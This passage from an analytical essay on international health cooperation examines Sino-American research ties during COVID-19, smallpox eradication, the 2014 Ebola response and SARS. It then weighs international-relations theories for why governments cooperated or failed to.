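strength of link = joint papers ÷ √(Chinese papers × American papers)

The percentages imply about 220 joint papers in the first period and 212 in the second. The strength of the link was 0.13 in the first period, when there were 1,341 Chinese and 2,122 American papers, and 0.15 in the second, when there were 1,671 Chinese and 1,202 American papers. By this measure the link strengthened by about 15%, while the raw share rose by 36%.

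American scientists also came to rely more on Chinese partners. The same figures imply that the share of American papers with a Chinese co-author rose from about 10% to 18%, while the share of Chinese papers with an American co-author fell from about 16% to 13%. Chinese doctors had most of the early patients and could publish many papers without foreign help.

*One-year in* (Wagner, Cai and colleagues, 2022) covers coronavirus research from all of 2020, using about 92,000 papers that gave authors' addresses. Chinese authors contributed to 12.6% of them, compared with 24% in 2018 and 2019. The share of papers with authors from more than one country was 22%, down from 32%. The two studies share several researchers but put the pre-pandemic international share at 42% and 32%, probably because they included different kinds of publications, so their percentages are safer to compare within each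 study than between them.

Jenny Lee and John Haupt, by contrast, reported in 2021 that countries had increased their share of internationally coauthored papers during the pandemic. But they agreed with Fry and colleagues that very few developing countries took part in the earliest research, as Wagner and colleagues note.

Fry and colleagues saw their results as evidence against reports that Chinese scientists were withholding information. Counts of joint papers cannot show whether they were, because a scientist can write papers with American colleagues and still withhold an important dataset. Some of the early papers must also have come from partnerships, or even projects, that began before the pandemic, and a single author with posts in both countries can make a paper count as international. But the counts also miss some of the most valuable sharing, since thousands of scientists used Zhang's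 genome without writing a paper with him.

The lag between research and publication may explain why a decline appeared only later. An analysis for the journal Nature in 2022 found that the number of joint papers by Chinese and American scientists, across all fields, fell in 2021 for the first time. The number of authors listing addresses in both countries had dropped by more than 20% in three years, so part of the decline may have come from people giving up a second post in the other country. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* dates the fall in joint papers from 2018 instead, and adds that Chinese collaboration with the European Union kept growing. If so, the pandemic cannot fully explain the American decline, because it disrupted travel to Europe too.

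### Chinese controls on publication

In April 2020, notices on two Chinese universities' websites described a new approval process for papers on the origin of the virus. Authors needed permission from their university, the education ministry and a government task force before submitting one to a journal. The universities soon removed the notices.

Wagner and colleagues suggest that this rule may have made Chinese scientists less willing to work with foreigners, but their figures show no such effect on coronavirus research as a whole. The share of Chinese papers with a foreign co-author rose from 21% in the first quarter of 2020 to 32% in the last, which was slightly above its pre-pandemic level. China's total output fell, but so did its COVID-19 cases, and other countries' output also rose and fell with their outbreaks. The rule could still have seriously damaged research on the virus's origin,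 which made up only a small part of the total.

In June 2020 a team at Wuhan University asked NIH to remove the team's early virus sequences from another public database, and NIH did so. The American biologist Jesse Bloom recovered some of the data from cloud storage in 2021. He suggested that the team had wanted to obscure their existence, and questioned the team's statement that it had collected the samples on or after 30 January 2020.

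Débarre and Hensel (2024) dispute this in *A critical reexamination of recovered SARS-CoV-2 sequencing data*. They point out that the team never told readers of its paper that the raw data were public. The paper also listed the main mutations, which would have been odd if the team wanted to hide them. If the collection dates are right, the samples come from about two months after the first known patients fell ill and reveal little about how the outbreak began. Still, removing the data made it harder for outsiders to check the team's work, and the team did not publicly explain the removal at the time.

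### American investigations and the Wuhan grant

The US Justice Department had started the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight Chinese economic espionage. Prosecutors also used it against academics who had not disclosed Chinese jobs or grants. In December 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of lying about his paid work for a university in Wuhan. A month later prosecutors dropped the charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, because they could no longer prove them.

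MIT Technology Review found 77 cases under the US Justice Department's China Initiative. Only about a quarter included charges of economic espionage, and nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. The department ended the programme in February 2022. It denied that prosecutors had been biased but accepted that many people thought they were.

Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 academics of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022, and found that 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Frightened scientists may have been more likely to respond, and many people who think about leaving stay. But in 2021 more than 1,400 scientists of Chinese descent switched from an American affiliation to a Chinese one, 22% more than the year before. Investigations of scientists with ties to China were probably only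 one cause, since China was also recruiting heavily and the pandemic had separated many scientists from their families.

American political pressure also affected coronavirus research during the pandemic. Since 2014 NIH had funded a study of bat coronaviruses by EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that passed about $600,000 to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. On 17 April 2020 a reporter asked Trump about the grant, and he said he would end it very quickly. NIH cancelled it a week later. Seventy-seven American Nobel laureates protested that the decision was political.

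The health department's inspector general agreed in 2023 that NIH had cancelled the grant improperly, but also found that NIH and EcoHealth had supervised the work poorly. EcoHealth had filed one progress report almost two years late. NIH therefore had good reasons to examine the grant, but cancelled it before doing so properly.

### A narrower agreement and tighter funding

American and Chinese government agencies work together under a science agreement that Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed in 1979. It lapsed in August 2024, and the two governments renewed it on 13 December for five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024). McKenzie (2024) reports that the renewed agreement covers only basic research and excludes work on critical and emerging technologies.

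The old text had also encouraged cooperation between universities, but the new one covers only work between the two governments. Washington also obtained a promise not to arbitrarily detain visiting researchers or stop them leaving, and an annex on exchanging government data. The agreement does not oblige either side to start any project. *Shifting tech landscape* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency ECNS, lists public health among the subjects the agreement still covers. CSIS, however, calls cooperation between the two governments "highly constrained".

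The two countries' students and scientists also have fewer chances to meet. The number of Chinese students in the United States fell from about 372,000 in 2019–20 to about 266,000 in 2024–25, and in 2025 the State Department threatened to "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas. Only 469 Americans were reported to be studying in China in 2023. NIH has also stopped American scientists from passing any of its money to partners in any foreign country.

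The United States may widen its ban on funding research with China. On 29 May 2026 the White House budget office proposed new rules for all federal grants. Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that the rules would in effect extend a 2011 ban on NASA-funded projects with China to every federal agency. The proposal drew nearly half a million public comments. The Post analysed 50,000 of them and found that about 88% were negative. Congress has blocked the budget office from finalising the rules before 11 December 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026).

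A bill introduced in Congress in May 2026 would stop scientists from using federal money to work with blacklisted Chinese institutions and people. It would cover shared data, joint papers and joint supervision of students, according to *Science Decoupling Hurts Human Progress* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily.

Private organisations can also cut ties by being too cautious. In March 2026 NeurIPS, a leading conference on AI research, published rules that appeared to exclude every institution under American sanctions, including Huawei. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that the organisers apologised and reversed them four days after the row began, blaming a misunderstanding with their lawyers. By then some Chinese scientists had refused to help review papers, and Chinese scientific bodies had withdrawn travel funding and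 called for a boycott, which continued after the reversal.

### What scientists could share and what they could not

In January 2020 Chinese scientists could share patient data as well as the virus's genome. On 24 January The Lancet published a description by doctors in Wuhan of the first 41 confirmed cases. Almost a third of the patients had needed intensive care, and six had died. Foreign doctors relied heavily on such reports. *Real-Time Bibliometrics* counted 188 early COVID-19 papers in The Lancet, and the 41 with Chinese authors had received more than four-fifths of the citations.

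Personal ties were much less useful once the Chinese government had decided to withhold something. EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, had worked with the Wuhan institute for more than 15 years. In July 2020 NIH offered to restore his grant if he obtained a sample of the virus from the institute and arranged an outside inspection, among other conditions. He said the conditions were impossible to meet. NIH later asked EcoHealth for the institute's notebooks from the work NIH had funded, but never received them. In 2023 the US health department barred the institute from American funding for ten years.

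The United States probably would not have obtained the notebooks even if the grant had continued. According to the Congressional Research Service, China had already cut off access to American-funded coronavirus work at the institute in 2019, before the dispute over the pandemic began. American and Soviet scientists shared far more during the eradication of smallpox, when both governments wanted them to cooperate.

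Under the renewed science agreement, each government is to use its "best efforts" to give visiting researchers access to institutions, data and materials. That promise applies only to joint activities under the agreement, so the Chinese government can keep it without giving access to the Wuhan institute's records.

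## Smallpox eradication and the 2014 Ebola response: when rivals cooperated

The United States has worked with its main rivals against disease before. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both helped eradicate smallpox, and in 2014 the United States and China both sent people and supplies to fight Ebola in West Africa. Both efforts had advantages that the COVID-19 response lacked. The diseases were mostly far from the rivals' own cities, and the rivals did not accuse each other of causing them.

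### Smallpox before 1967

The most common form of smallpox killed about a third of its victims. By the 1950s vaccination had ended smallpox in North America and nearly all of Europe, but the disease was still common in South Asia, sub-Saharan Africa, Indonesia and Brazil. The head of the WHO proposed a worldwide campaign in 1953. The United States thought it too expensive and complicated, and the Soviet Union had walked out of the agency, according to the Science History Institute's *Political Ills*.

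The Soviets returned to the World Health Assembly at its 1958 meeting in Minneapolis. Their delegate Viktor Zhdanov, a deputy health minister, proposed eradicating smallpox within ten years. The Soviet Union had ended its own smallpox by 1936 but still recorded hundreds of imported cases a year. He argued that every country would have to keep vaccinating people while the virus survived anywhere, and that one joint campaign would cost less. He offered 25 million doses a year of freeze-dried vaccine, which stayed usable in hot places without refrigerators.

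The Assembly endorsed the goal in 1959 but set aside no special funds for it. Manela recounts in *A Pox on Your Narrative* that the American delegation had stayed silent because Washington was paying for a campaign against malaria in which the Soviets had no part. For several years the smallpox programme had one medical officer in Geneva, four field staff and at most $200,000 a year.

By 1965 the malaria campaign was failing and the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in poor countries. President Lyndon Johnson wanted a cheap, uncontroversial way to show that his country cooperated with others, and in May he promised to help end smallpox by 1975. His officials also told anti-communists at home that disease and poverty bred communism. But Donald Henderson, an American epidemiologist who later ran the smallpox campaign, says in the interview *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox*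 that his country got involved "indirectly", through a measles vaccination project in West Africa.

Even after Johnson's promise, American diplomats tried to limit the WHO budget that would pay for the campaign. Developing countries outvoted them in 1966 by the narrowest margin of any WHO budget vote. The intensified programme began the next year, when smallpox was still killing an estimated two million people a year.

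### Vaccine, money and credit

The Soviet Union gave nearly 1.7 billion doses of smallpox vaccine, more than four-fifths of all the doses countries donated. The United States gave about 190 million, mostly to west and central Africa. It also contributed $25 million of the campaign's $98 million in international funding and was the largest donor to WHO, which paid part of the rest. More than 150,000 health workers took part, most of them from the affected countries.

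Those countries spent roughly another $200 million of their own, according to WHO's official history of the campaign. The history estimates that eradication saves the world more than $1 billion a year. By these estimates, the whole effort paid for itself within about four months.

The United States and the Soviet Union argued over who would lead the smallpox campaign. WHO's Director-General, Marcolino Candau, feared it would fail as malaria eradication had and wanted the Americans to take responsibility, so his officials pressed Washington to send Henderson. Moscow objected that the campaign had been a Soviet idea and that a Russian should run it. But in 1967 the head of the Soviet delegation, Dmitry Venediktov, told Henderson that the Soviet government had "checked you out" and would support him.

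Henderson took care to keep that support. He publicly credited the Soviets with starting the campaign, and when some of their vaccine was substandard, he dealt with it privately. In 2020, by contrast, Chinese and European officials argued in public about defective masks. Manela thinks it also helped that WHO could take the credit, since neither superpower would have conceded it to the other.

Henderson later described the collaboration as almost free of trouble, but Manela found a more fragile relationship in the archives. The Soviet Union was secretly developing smallpox as a weapon throughout the campaign. Eradication made that weapon more dangerous because countries stopped vaccinating their people. The two governments could work together to end a disease without trusting each other, but the United States had no way of knowing what else Soviet virologists were doing.

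### Ring vaccination

The campaign at first aimed to vaccinate at least 80% of people in every affected country, because if a patient would infect five people on average in a population with no immunity, the outbreak shrinks only when more than four of those five are immune. This approach often failed. According to *Smallpox*, health workers in India and parts of Africa gave more vaccinations than there were people in the census, yet the disease persisted because much of the vaccine was of poor quality.

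In December 1966 William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, did not have enough vaccine for everyone. His team asked missionaries by radio where they had seen cases, then vaccinated the people around each patient. The outbreak stopped within months. This method, called surveillance and containment or ring vaccination, needs high immunity only where the virus is spreading. It suited smallpox unusually well because people rarely passed the virus on before they looked ill, the virus had no animal host, and the vaccine worked even a few days after exposure. COVID-19 had none of these traits, and in early 2020 there was no vaccine.

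Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, caught the last natural case of smallpox in October 1977 and recovered. The last death came a year later, after the virus apparently escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England. The World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated in May 1980.

### The slow response to Ebola

Ebola spreads through contact with the body fluids of people who are ill with it or have died from it. Guinea confirmed an outbreak in March 2014, and the virus soon reached Liberia and Sierra Leone. Doctors Without Borders warned in June that the outbreak was out of control, but WHO did not declare an international emergency until 8 August, when nearly 1,000 people had died.

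On 18 September the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2177, which called the outbreak "a threat to international peace and security". The United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014) reports that 130 countries co-sponsored it, more than any earlier resolution. The resolution urged governments to send staff and laboratories and to lift travel restrictions, but did not require them to. The Council acted 41 days after WHO's declaration, compared with five months in 2020.

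Most of the foreign help followed old ties. The United States concentrated on Liberia, where it sent almost 3,000 troops. Britain sent about 750 military personnel to Sierra Leone, its former colony, and France worked mainly in Guinea, its own former colony. China sent teams to all three countries, where about 1,200 of its medical and other specialists eventually served. UN records for 2014 cited in *China's Response to the 2014 Ebola Outbreak in West Africa* (Huang, 2017) show $1.76 billion from the United States, $364 million from Britain, $108 million from France and $47 million from China.

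Huang objects that the UN figure leaves out Chinese staff and many supplies, and that China was much poorer per person. Beijing put its total aid at $123 million, but even by that measure, the United States gave about eight times as much relative to the size of its economy. China did act early. Its first expert teams left on 11 August, according to China's National Health Commission's *How did the Chinese medical team help Africa fight Ebola?* (2015), while some Western aid groups were pulling their people out.

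### Where Americans and Chinese worked together

Gayle Smith, who coordinated the American response at the White House, describes in *How Foes Can Defeat a Common Enemy* how she sought Chinese help. She showed China's ambassador, Cui Tiankai, a graph of projected infections and told him that only two countries were big enough to "sit on that curve and bend it". In November he brought her a photograph of American soldiers unloading mobile laboratories from a Chinese plane.

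American and Chinese staff also worked together in a Chinese laboratory in Sierra Leone, as Susan Rice (2020), then Obama's national security adviser, recalls in *Six Crises*. In Liberia, the US Air Force lent forklifts to unload Chinese cargo, and Chinese soldiers trained Liberian engineers who then helped the US Army build a treatment centre. Some of the cooperation had begun long before Ebola. In *U.S.-China Collaboration in Combating the 2014 Ebola Outbreak in West Africa*, Aboaf counts 24 Chinese experts there who had graduated from a training programme that the US CDC had supported for 15 years.

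The two countries otherwise worked mostly in parallel. Smith writes that their militaries attended the same planning meetings but did not coordinate in practice, and Aboaf found that each country built its treatment centres to its own timetable. Many opened too late, and The New York Times reported in 2015 that 11 American-built centres in Liberia had treated only 28 Ebola patients. *The Chinese Ebola Diagnostic and Treatment Center in Liberia* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2015) reports that the Chinese centre there took in 77 patients in about five months. Liberians had already slowed the epidemic by changing how they buried the dead and cared for the sick, with foreign help in testing and tracing contacts. Joint planning might have put beds in the right places sooner, but there is little evidence that cooperation between Washington and Beijing decided the outcome.

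They also quarrelled over a drug. A Chinese company used the patent for ZMapp, an American treatment, to develop a version it could make faster. Some American officials complained of infringement. In 2015 the companies agreed that the American one would sell the new drug everywhere except China.

After the epidemic, both governments supported the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), which the African Union launched in 2017. They had agreed to do so jointly in a 2016 memorandum. But American officials opposed China's offer to build the agency's headquarters, and one claimed that Beijing would use the building to spy on genetic data, according to South China Morning Post's *After US retreat, China breaks ground on Africa CDC headquarters project*. China called the claim ridiculous and started construction in December 2020.

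### The conditions compared

| | Smallpox | Ebola, 2014 | SARS, 2003 | COVID-19, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the disease was | Mostly poorer countries | Mostly three West African countries | Mainly China, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Singapore and Canada | Almost everywhere |
| Did the rivals dispute its source? | No | No | Hardly | Bitterly |
| Danger to the rivals' own people | Imported cases | A few imported cases; Chinese workers in the region | High in China, low in the United States | High in both |
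| Cost of helping | Money and spare vaccine | Money, staff and some risk to them | Little for the United States | Masks and doses needed at home |
| Who got the credit | Mostly WHO | Each government claimed its share | Mostly WHO | Each government claimed its own and attacked the other's |

The most important difference is probably how much a country had to give up to help others. The Soviet Union had vaccine to spare because its own people were already protected, and sending troops to Liberia did not cause shortages in American hospitals. A government that gave away masks in March 2020 would have endangered its own nurses.

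Some fear can make governments more generous. Beijing worried about its workers and investments in West Africa, and the Chinese health minister said openly that her country was helping itself by giving aid. President Obama announced on 16 September that he would send troops, two weeks before doctors diagnosed the first Ebola patient in Dallas. These dates don't fit the suggestion by NDU Press (2016), the publisher of an American military university, that the Dallas cases pushed him into acting. Fear at home also led China to bar athletes from the affected countries from some events at the Youth Olympics in Nanjing that August.

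Smith advises keeping a health emergency separate from the rest of the relationship. That was possible in 2014 because Ebola was unrelated to the disputes between Washington and Beijing, whereas in 2020 the pandemic itself became a subject of dispute.

Governments also had more time in the earlier cases. Ebola infections were doubling about every three weeks in September 2014, so the 41 days before the Security Council acted allowed a roughly fourfold increase. If infections double every four days, the same delay allows a roughly 1,200-fold increase.

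### Cases in which cooperation failed

Smallpox and Ebola are famous because the campaigns succeeded, so they are weak evidence of how often such conditions lead to cooperation. Zhdanov's proposal had almost all the same advantages in 1958 as in 1967, but the Americans ignored it for seven years. When Ebola broke out in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018, the United States and China both sent help, but Aboaf found no evidence that they worked together. The disease was again in Africa and nobody blamed either country for it, but by then the two were fighting a trade war. Favourable conditions evidently don't produce cooperation unless both governments also want it.

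A dispute over a disease's origin can block cooperation, as happened with AIDS in the 1980s. Soviet intelligence spread the false story that the American army had created the virus at Fort Detrick in Maryland, the same laboratory that Chinese officials wanted WHO to investigate in 2021. American health officials told the Soviet government in 1987 that they would not work with it on AIDS while the campaign continued. The campaign faded later that year, when Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better relations and Soviet scientists disowned the story.

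SARS is the closest comparison with COVID-19. It began in southern China in November 2002, but WHO received official notice only in February 2003. Chinese officials hid the outbreak's scale until April, when they raised Beijing's case count from 37 to 339. President George W. Bush phoned China's leader, Hu Jintao, that month to offer help, and did not demand compensation. The two countries later expanded their joint work on new diseases.

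A Chinese cover-up does not by itself cause a rupture. But SARS infected only about 8,100 people worldwide and killed 774, none of them in the United States. Patients were most infectious after they were clearly ill, so hospitals could stop the spread by isolating them, and the epidemic was over by July. Bush also had no election that year and wanted Chinese help with North Korea's nuclear programme. Any of these differences could explain the calmer response, and one case is not enough to tell which of them mattered.

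China even admitted a laboratory accident. In spring 2004, researchers caught SARS at a virology institute in Beijing. The outbreak infected nine people and killed one, the mother of a researcher. The government announced the cases and punished senior officials, including the head of China's disease control agency, who resigned. It had much less to fear from disclosure than in 2020, because the outbreak was small and had not spread abroad.

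## Explanations for weak cooperation, tested against the cases

The failures of 2020, like the calmer response to SARS, have many possible causes. Scholars of international relations have blamed rivalry between states, the lack of a leading power, weak institutions, the kinds of goods governments needed, domestic politics and the speed of the shock. Each of the six fits some of what happened in 2020, so the other cases are a better test.

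### Rivalry and relative loss

Realists believe that states look after themselves first because no higher authority will protect them. An essay for E-International Relations argues that realists would expect governments to put national measures ahead of cooperation, as they did in 2020. *Addressing COVID-19 during times of competitive politics and failed institutions* interprets the travel bans, the hoarding and Italy's unanswered request in the same way.

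The claim is hard to disprove when put that broadly, because a government that shares its masks usually expects to gain too. Duck of Minerva's *No, Realism cannot explain the international Covid-19 response* argues that realism can explain the response as an inclination but not as a scholarly theory.

The political scientist Joseph Grieco made a more testable argument in 1988. He proposed that a state cares about its partner's gain as well as its own:

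*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

Here *V* is the state's own gain, *W* is its partner's gain, and *k* measures how much the state minds falling behind. Suppose a joint project would give the United States a gain of 6 and China a gain of 10. If *k* is 0.5, the project is worth 6 − 2 = 4 to the United States, which accepts. If *k* is 2, it is worth 6 − 8 = −2, so the United States refuses, even though both countries would gain.

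In 2020, France and Germany blocked supplies to other EU members, while China nearly tripled its sales of protective garments to the United States. If *k* is high between rivals and low between allies, allies should have shared masks and rivals should have withheld them. Grieco's argument better explains why American officials opposed issuing IMF reserve assets, partly because China and Iran would receive some. It also fits the dispute over whether a UN resolution should mention WHO.

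Rivalry can even make states more generous. According to another E-International Relations article, the United States and the Soviet Union tried to outdo each other in fighting smallpox. During COVID-19, China and Taiwan both gave away masks, partly to win friends.

*The Song Remains the Same* (Drezner 2020) traces the low level of cooperation to conditions that existed before the pandemic. Power was slowly shifting towards two dominant states, and politics in both had turned against open trade. In 2008, companies with complex international supply chains had successfully resisted protectionism. By 2020, populists had strengthened the protectionist side, and Washington and Beijing were already in a trade war. This helps to explain why governments entered the pandemic less willing to cooperate. It cannot explain why the United States reversed its position on the IMF's reserve assets within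 11 months, because the distribution of power barely changed in that time.

### The missing leader

The economist Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump of the 1930s was so deep because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States would not. He thought a leading state had to keep its market open to imports, keep lending abroad and provide emergency credit in a panic. In 2020 such a leader would also have kept exporting masks and helped poor countries to buy them.

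Colin Kahl and Thomas Wright make a similar case in their book *Aftershocks* (2021). In Brookings' *Will COVID-19 mark the end of the old international order?* (2021), Wright describes the pandemic as a global shock without international leadership. He was surprised by how little other countries could do about it. The rest of the G7 could have coordinated without Washington but hardly did. China did not lead either, and Wright thinks its conditions on aid and its diplomats' attacks alienated European governments that had wanted to work with it.

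The Federal Reserve's swap lines support Kindleberger's argument. Drezner calls them the one area of "unparalleled American leadership" in the crisis, and finance was also where international cooperation worked best. The SARS response is a counterexample, because WHO led it rather than any single state. COVAX is a partial counterexample. It started without American support and eventually delivered nearly two billion vaccine doses, but many arrived too late for the worst waves.

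The theory also does not explain why a state that could lead decides not to. Johnson (2020) concedes in *Ordinary Patterns in an Extraordinary Crisis* that international relations research offers little on this question.

### Weak institutions

According to Johnson, international organisations need enough protection from their member states to stop powerful members fighting over them, but not so much that members cannot control the staff and the organisation becomes unaccountable. WHO had little protection, so when Washington suspected the agency of favouring China, it could punish WHO by cutting off its largest source of money.

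*COVID‐19 and Policy Responses by International Organizations* argues that organisations with more authority and administrative capacity are better able to respond to a shock. The EU fits this well, because the Commission achieved the most where it already had legal powers.

SARS does not fit this explanation. In 2003 the International Health Regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had no treaty duty to report the new disease. WHO still publicly pressured Beijing. Its staff then tried to write the methods they had used into the new Regulations. Johnson recounts that Brazil, Canada, China, India and Russia were among the states that kept WHO from getting real power over governments that broke the rules.

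WHO's weakness was therefore partly a choice by its members, any of which might one day be blamed for an outbreak. Welsh's *International Cooperation Failures in the Face of the COVID-19 Pandemic* gives the example of H1N1 influenza, which was first detected in the United States.

### The kind of good

Scott Barrett, an economist who studies global public goods, argues that governments' incentives depend on how their efforts combine. His argument explains much of the uneven record in 2020. In designing a vaccine, for example, only the best effort counts. Wright says the EU spent about 1.5 or 1.6 billion on developing vaccines, less than a tenth of what the United States spent.

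Eradicating a disease benefits every country, but each would prefer that others pay for it. Barrett has noted that the smallpox campaign almost failed for lack of a modest sum.

Welsh thinks scholars have focused too much on free riding in pandemics. She considers the distribution of costs and benefits a bigger problem. An early warning is little use to a poor country that cannot act on it, so its government has less reason to pay for surveillance that mainly protects rich countries. She also points to governments' failure to keep their commitments and their uncertainty about what others will do.

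In 2020, governments spent enormous sums on masks and vaccines and fought over who would get them. This supports Welsh's view of the emergency itself, because if free riding had been the main problem, governments would have spent too little and waited for others to pay. Free riding better explains the years before 2020, when governments neglected stockpiles and disease surveillance.

The kind of good cannot explain timing, however, such as the seven years the United States took to back smallpox eradication.

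### Leaders and domestic politics

Many accounts blame weak cooperation on Trump, Xi and other nationalist leaders. According to Think Global Health's *Pandemics, Pathological Politics and International Order*, Kahl and Wright argue in *Aftershocks* that Trump treated the pandemic as a problem with China rather than a global health crisis. But Angela Merkel and Emmanuel Macron, who strongly supported European cooperation, restricted mask exports before Trump did.

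In *The Tragedy of Liberal Democratic Governance in the Face of Global Threats*, Muraille, Naccache and Pillot (2022) suggest that liberal governments struggle with global threats because they put the individual first and avoid imposing one idea of the common good. They also argue that countries can coordinate only if they see a threat in the same way, which fits the inaction of February 2020. Their argument about liberalism is less convincing, because New Zealand and South Korea are liberal democracies that controlled the virus well, and China's authoritarian government hid early warnings.

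The change of American president in January 2021 is a better test of how much leaders matter. Joe Biden kept the United States in WHO on his first day and soon pledged COVAX $4 billion that Congress had approved before he took office. In June 2021 the G7 promised 870 million vaccine doses to other countries, 500 million of them American. The total was less than 8% of the 11 billion doses WHO's head thought the world needed, but far more than Trump had offered.

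Biden still put Americans first. In March 2021 the United States held millions of AstraZeneca doses that its regulator had not authorised, and it lent only about 4 million to Canada and Mexico. He kept Trump's ban on most European travellers until November 2021, and three weeks after lifting it he barred most travellers from eight countries in southern Africa because of Omicron. Wright argues that this happened because governments answer to their own citizens, who wanted vaccines at home first.

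Relations with Beijing did not recover under Biden either. He kept most of Trump's tariffs, and American and Chinese officials quarrelled in front of reporters at their first senior meeting, in Alaska in March 2021. That July, China refused to let WHO audit laboratories in Wuhan. Policy Magazine's *‘Aftershocks’* notes that Trump's departure did not restore the old order.

The comparison is imperfect because conditions had changed too. Masks were plentiful by 2021, and the United States would soon have more vaccine than it needed, so giving supplies away was easier. WHO membership is a better test because US relations with China were poor throughout. The United States moved to leave under Trump, stayed under Biden and left after Trump returned to office. Membership clearly depended on who was president, but no American president has persuaded China to release the missing records.

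### The speed of the shock

A sudden crisis brings a serious threat, little time and poor information. All of these make hoarding more attractive, even to governments that normally cooperate. Suppose two governments that trade masks each gain 3 a year if both stay open and 1 if both hoard. One that hoards while the other stays open gains 5 that year, but the other then hoards too from the next year on. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be how much a government values next year's gains compared with this year's. Staying open is the better choice if

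δ ≥ (*T* − *R*) ÷ (*T* − *P*)

where *T* is the gain from hoarding first, *R* the gain if both stay open, and *P* the gain if both hoard. In a normal year δ must be at least (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5. If hospitals are filling up and hoarding first is worth 21, it must be at least 18 ÷ 20 = 0.9. A minister who could lose office within weeks over unprotected nurses is unlikely to value the future that highly. Once factories catch up, *T* falls and staying open makes sense again. This fits the short life of Germany's ban on exports to the rest of the EU.

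The financial panic of 2008 was as sudden as the pandemic, but the main central banks expanded their swap lines within weeks. Time pressure seems to damage cooperation most when governments need the same scarce goods. Ample time does not guarantee agreement either. Governments began negotiating the Pandemic Agreement in December 2021 and still have not finished its annex on sharing samples and vaccines.

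### The cases compared

In the table below, "fits" means that a case turned out roughly as the explanation predicts.

| Case | Rivalry | Leading state | Institutions | Kind of good | Leaders | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 worldwide | Mixed | Fits | Fits | Fits | Mixed | Fits |
| EU, 2020 | Against | Mixed | Fits | Fits | Against | Fits |
| Financial crisis, 2008–09 | Fits | Fits | Against | Fits | Fits | Against |
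| Smallpox | Against | Mixed | Against | Mixed | Fits | Fits |
| Ebola, 2014 | Mixed | Fits | Against | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| SARS, 2003 | Fits | Against | Against | Fits | Fits | Mixed |

Many of these verdicts are debatable. For example, Ebola is rated "mixed" for rivalry because the United States and China were rivals in 2014 but got on much better than in 2020.

Weak institutions are the explanation that fits the cases in the table worst, since governments cooperated in four of the six cases without strong ones. Strong institutions are therefore not necessary for cooperation, though they may still help, as they seem to have done in the EU. The kind of good involved is the explanation that fits best, but it is also the easiest to adjust after the fact, because an observer who knows the result can usually find a feature of the good that accounts for it.

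The table's six cases are too few to separate the effects of six causes. Even if each cause were simply present or absent, there would be 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations. Calculating a weight for each cause, plus a starting level of cooperation, would involve seven unknowns and only six observations, so many different answers would fit perfectly. The cases also influenced one another, as when SARS led to the Regulations that governed the COVID-19 response. Adding published studies does not help much, because most of the articles in *Scoping review of international relations theories in health security* are about COVID-19.

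Comparisons within a single case are more informative because fewer things change. Washington and Beijing agreed to postpone poor countries' debt payments while they were fighting over WHO, so their rivalry, their leaders and the speed of the shock can't explain why they cooperated on debt but not on WHO.

### Was cooperation better than its reputation?

Johnson describes blaming international organisations, putting short-term interests first and dividing over expert advice as ordinary behaviour, and disputes the assumption behind the term "breakdown" that governments usually cooperate in pandemics. Governments were not unusually selfish in 2020 by the standard of the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, when several restricted flights from Mexico or banned pork imports, and rich countries had reserved most of the vaccine in advance.

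Some things also went better than people feared. Scientists shared genomes and wrote papers together, and central banks prevented a financial collapse. The first large vaccine trials succeeded within a year. The American company Pfizer and the German company BioNTech developed one of the vaccines together, and Pfizer said it needed 280 materials and components from 19 countries. David Dollar, who interviewed Wright for Brookings, pointed out that world trade recovered much faster than anyone had expected.

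But much of this success required little agreement between governments. Officials repeatedly described the financial response to Wright and Kahl as "correlation without coordination." Central banks took similar measures because each needed to rescue its own economy, and this helped the others. Companies kept trading to make money. It is good that so much of the world economy can survive without a common plan, but this is weak evidence of how governments behave when cooperation requires a sacrifice. COVAX, a harder test, missed its target by a wide margin in 2021.

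### How many deaths could cooperation have prevented?

WHO estimates that the pandemic caused 14.9 million more deaths in 2020 and 2021 than would be expected in normal years. National policy clearly affected the toll. By the end of 2021, the United States had recorded about 2,500 COVID-19 deaths per million people, and Canada about 800. Canada faced the same or slightly worse world conditions, since it made no COVID-19 vaccines and depended on American respirators. If the United States had matched Canada's rate, about 560,000 fewer Americans would have died. Policy did not cause all of that gap, because Americans were also less healthy on average and many lacked health insurance.

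Kahl and Wright likewise attribute the early successes of places such as Taiwan and South Korea mainly to domestic measures shaped by hard experience of earlier outbreaks, according to Think Global Health. Every country went through the pandemic in the same badly coordinated world, so these successes do not show that international cooperation mattered little. Differences between countries can show how much a government could achieve alone, but not how many people would have died worldwide if governments had worked together.

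Modelling by researchers at Imperial College London estimated that about 600,000 more deaths (about 4% of WHO's total deaths) would have been prevented if every country had met WHO's goal of vaccinating 40% of its people by the end of 2021. A University of Warwick team estimated that fairer vaccine distribution could have saved 1.3 million lives (about 9%) over the same period. Both estimates assume that poor countries could have administered the extra doses promptly, which was not always true.

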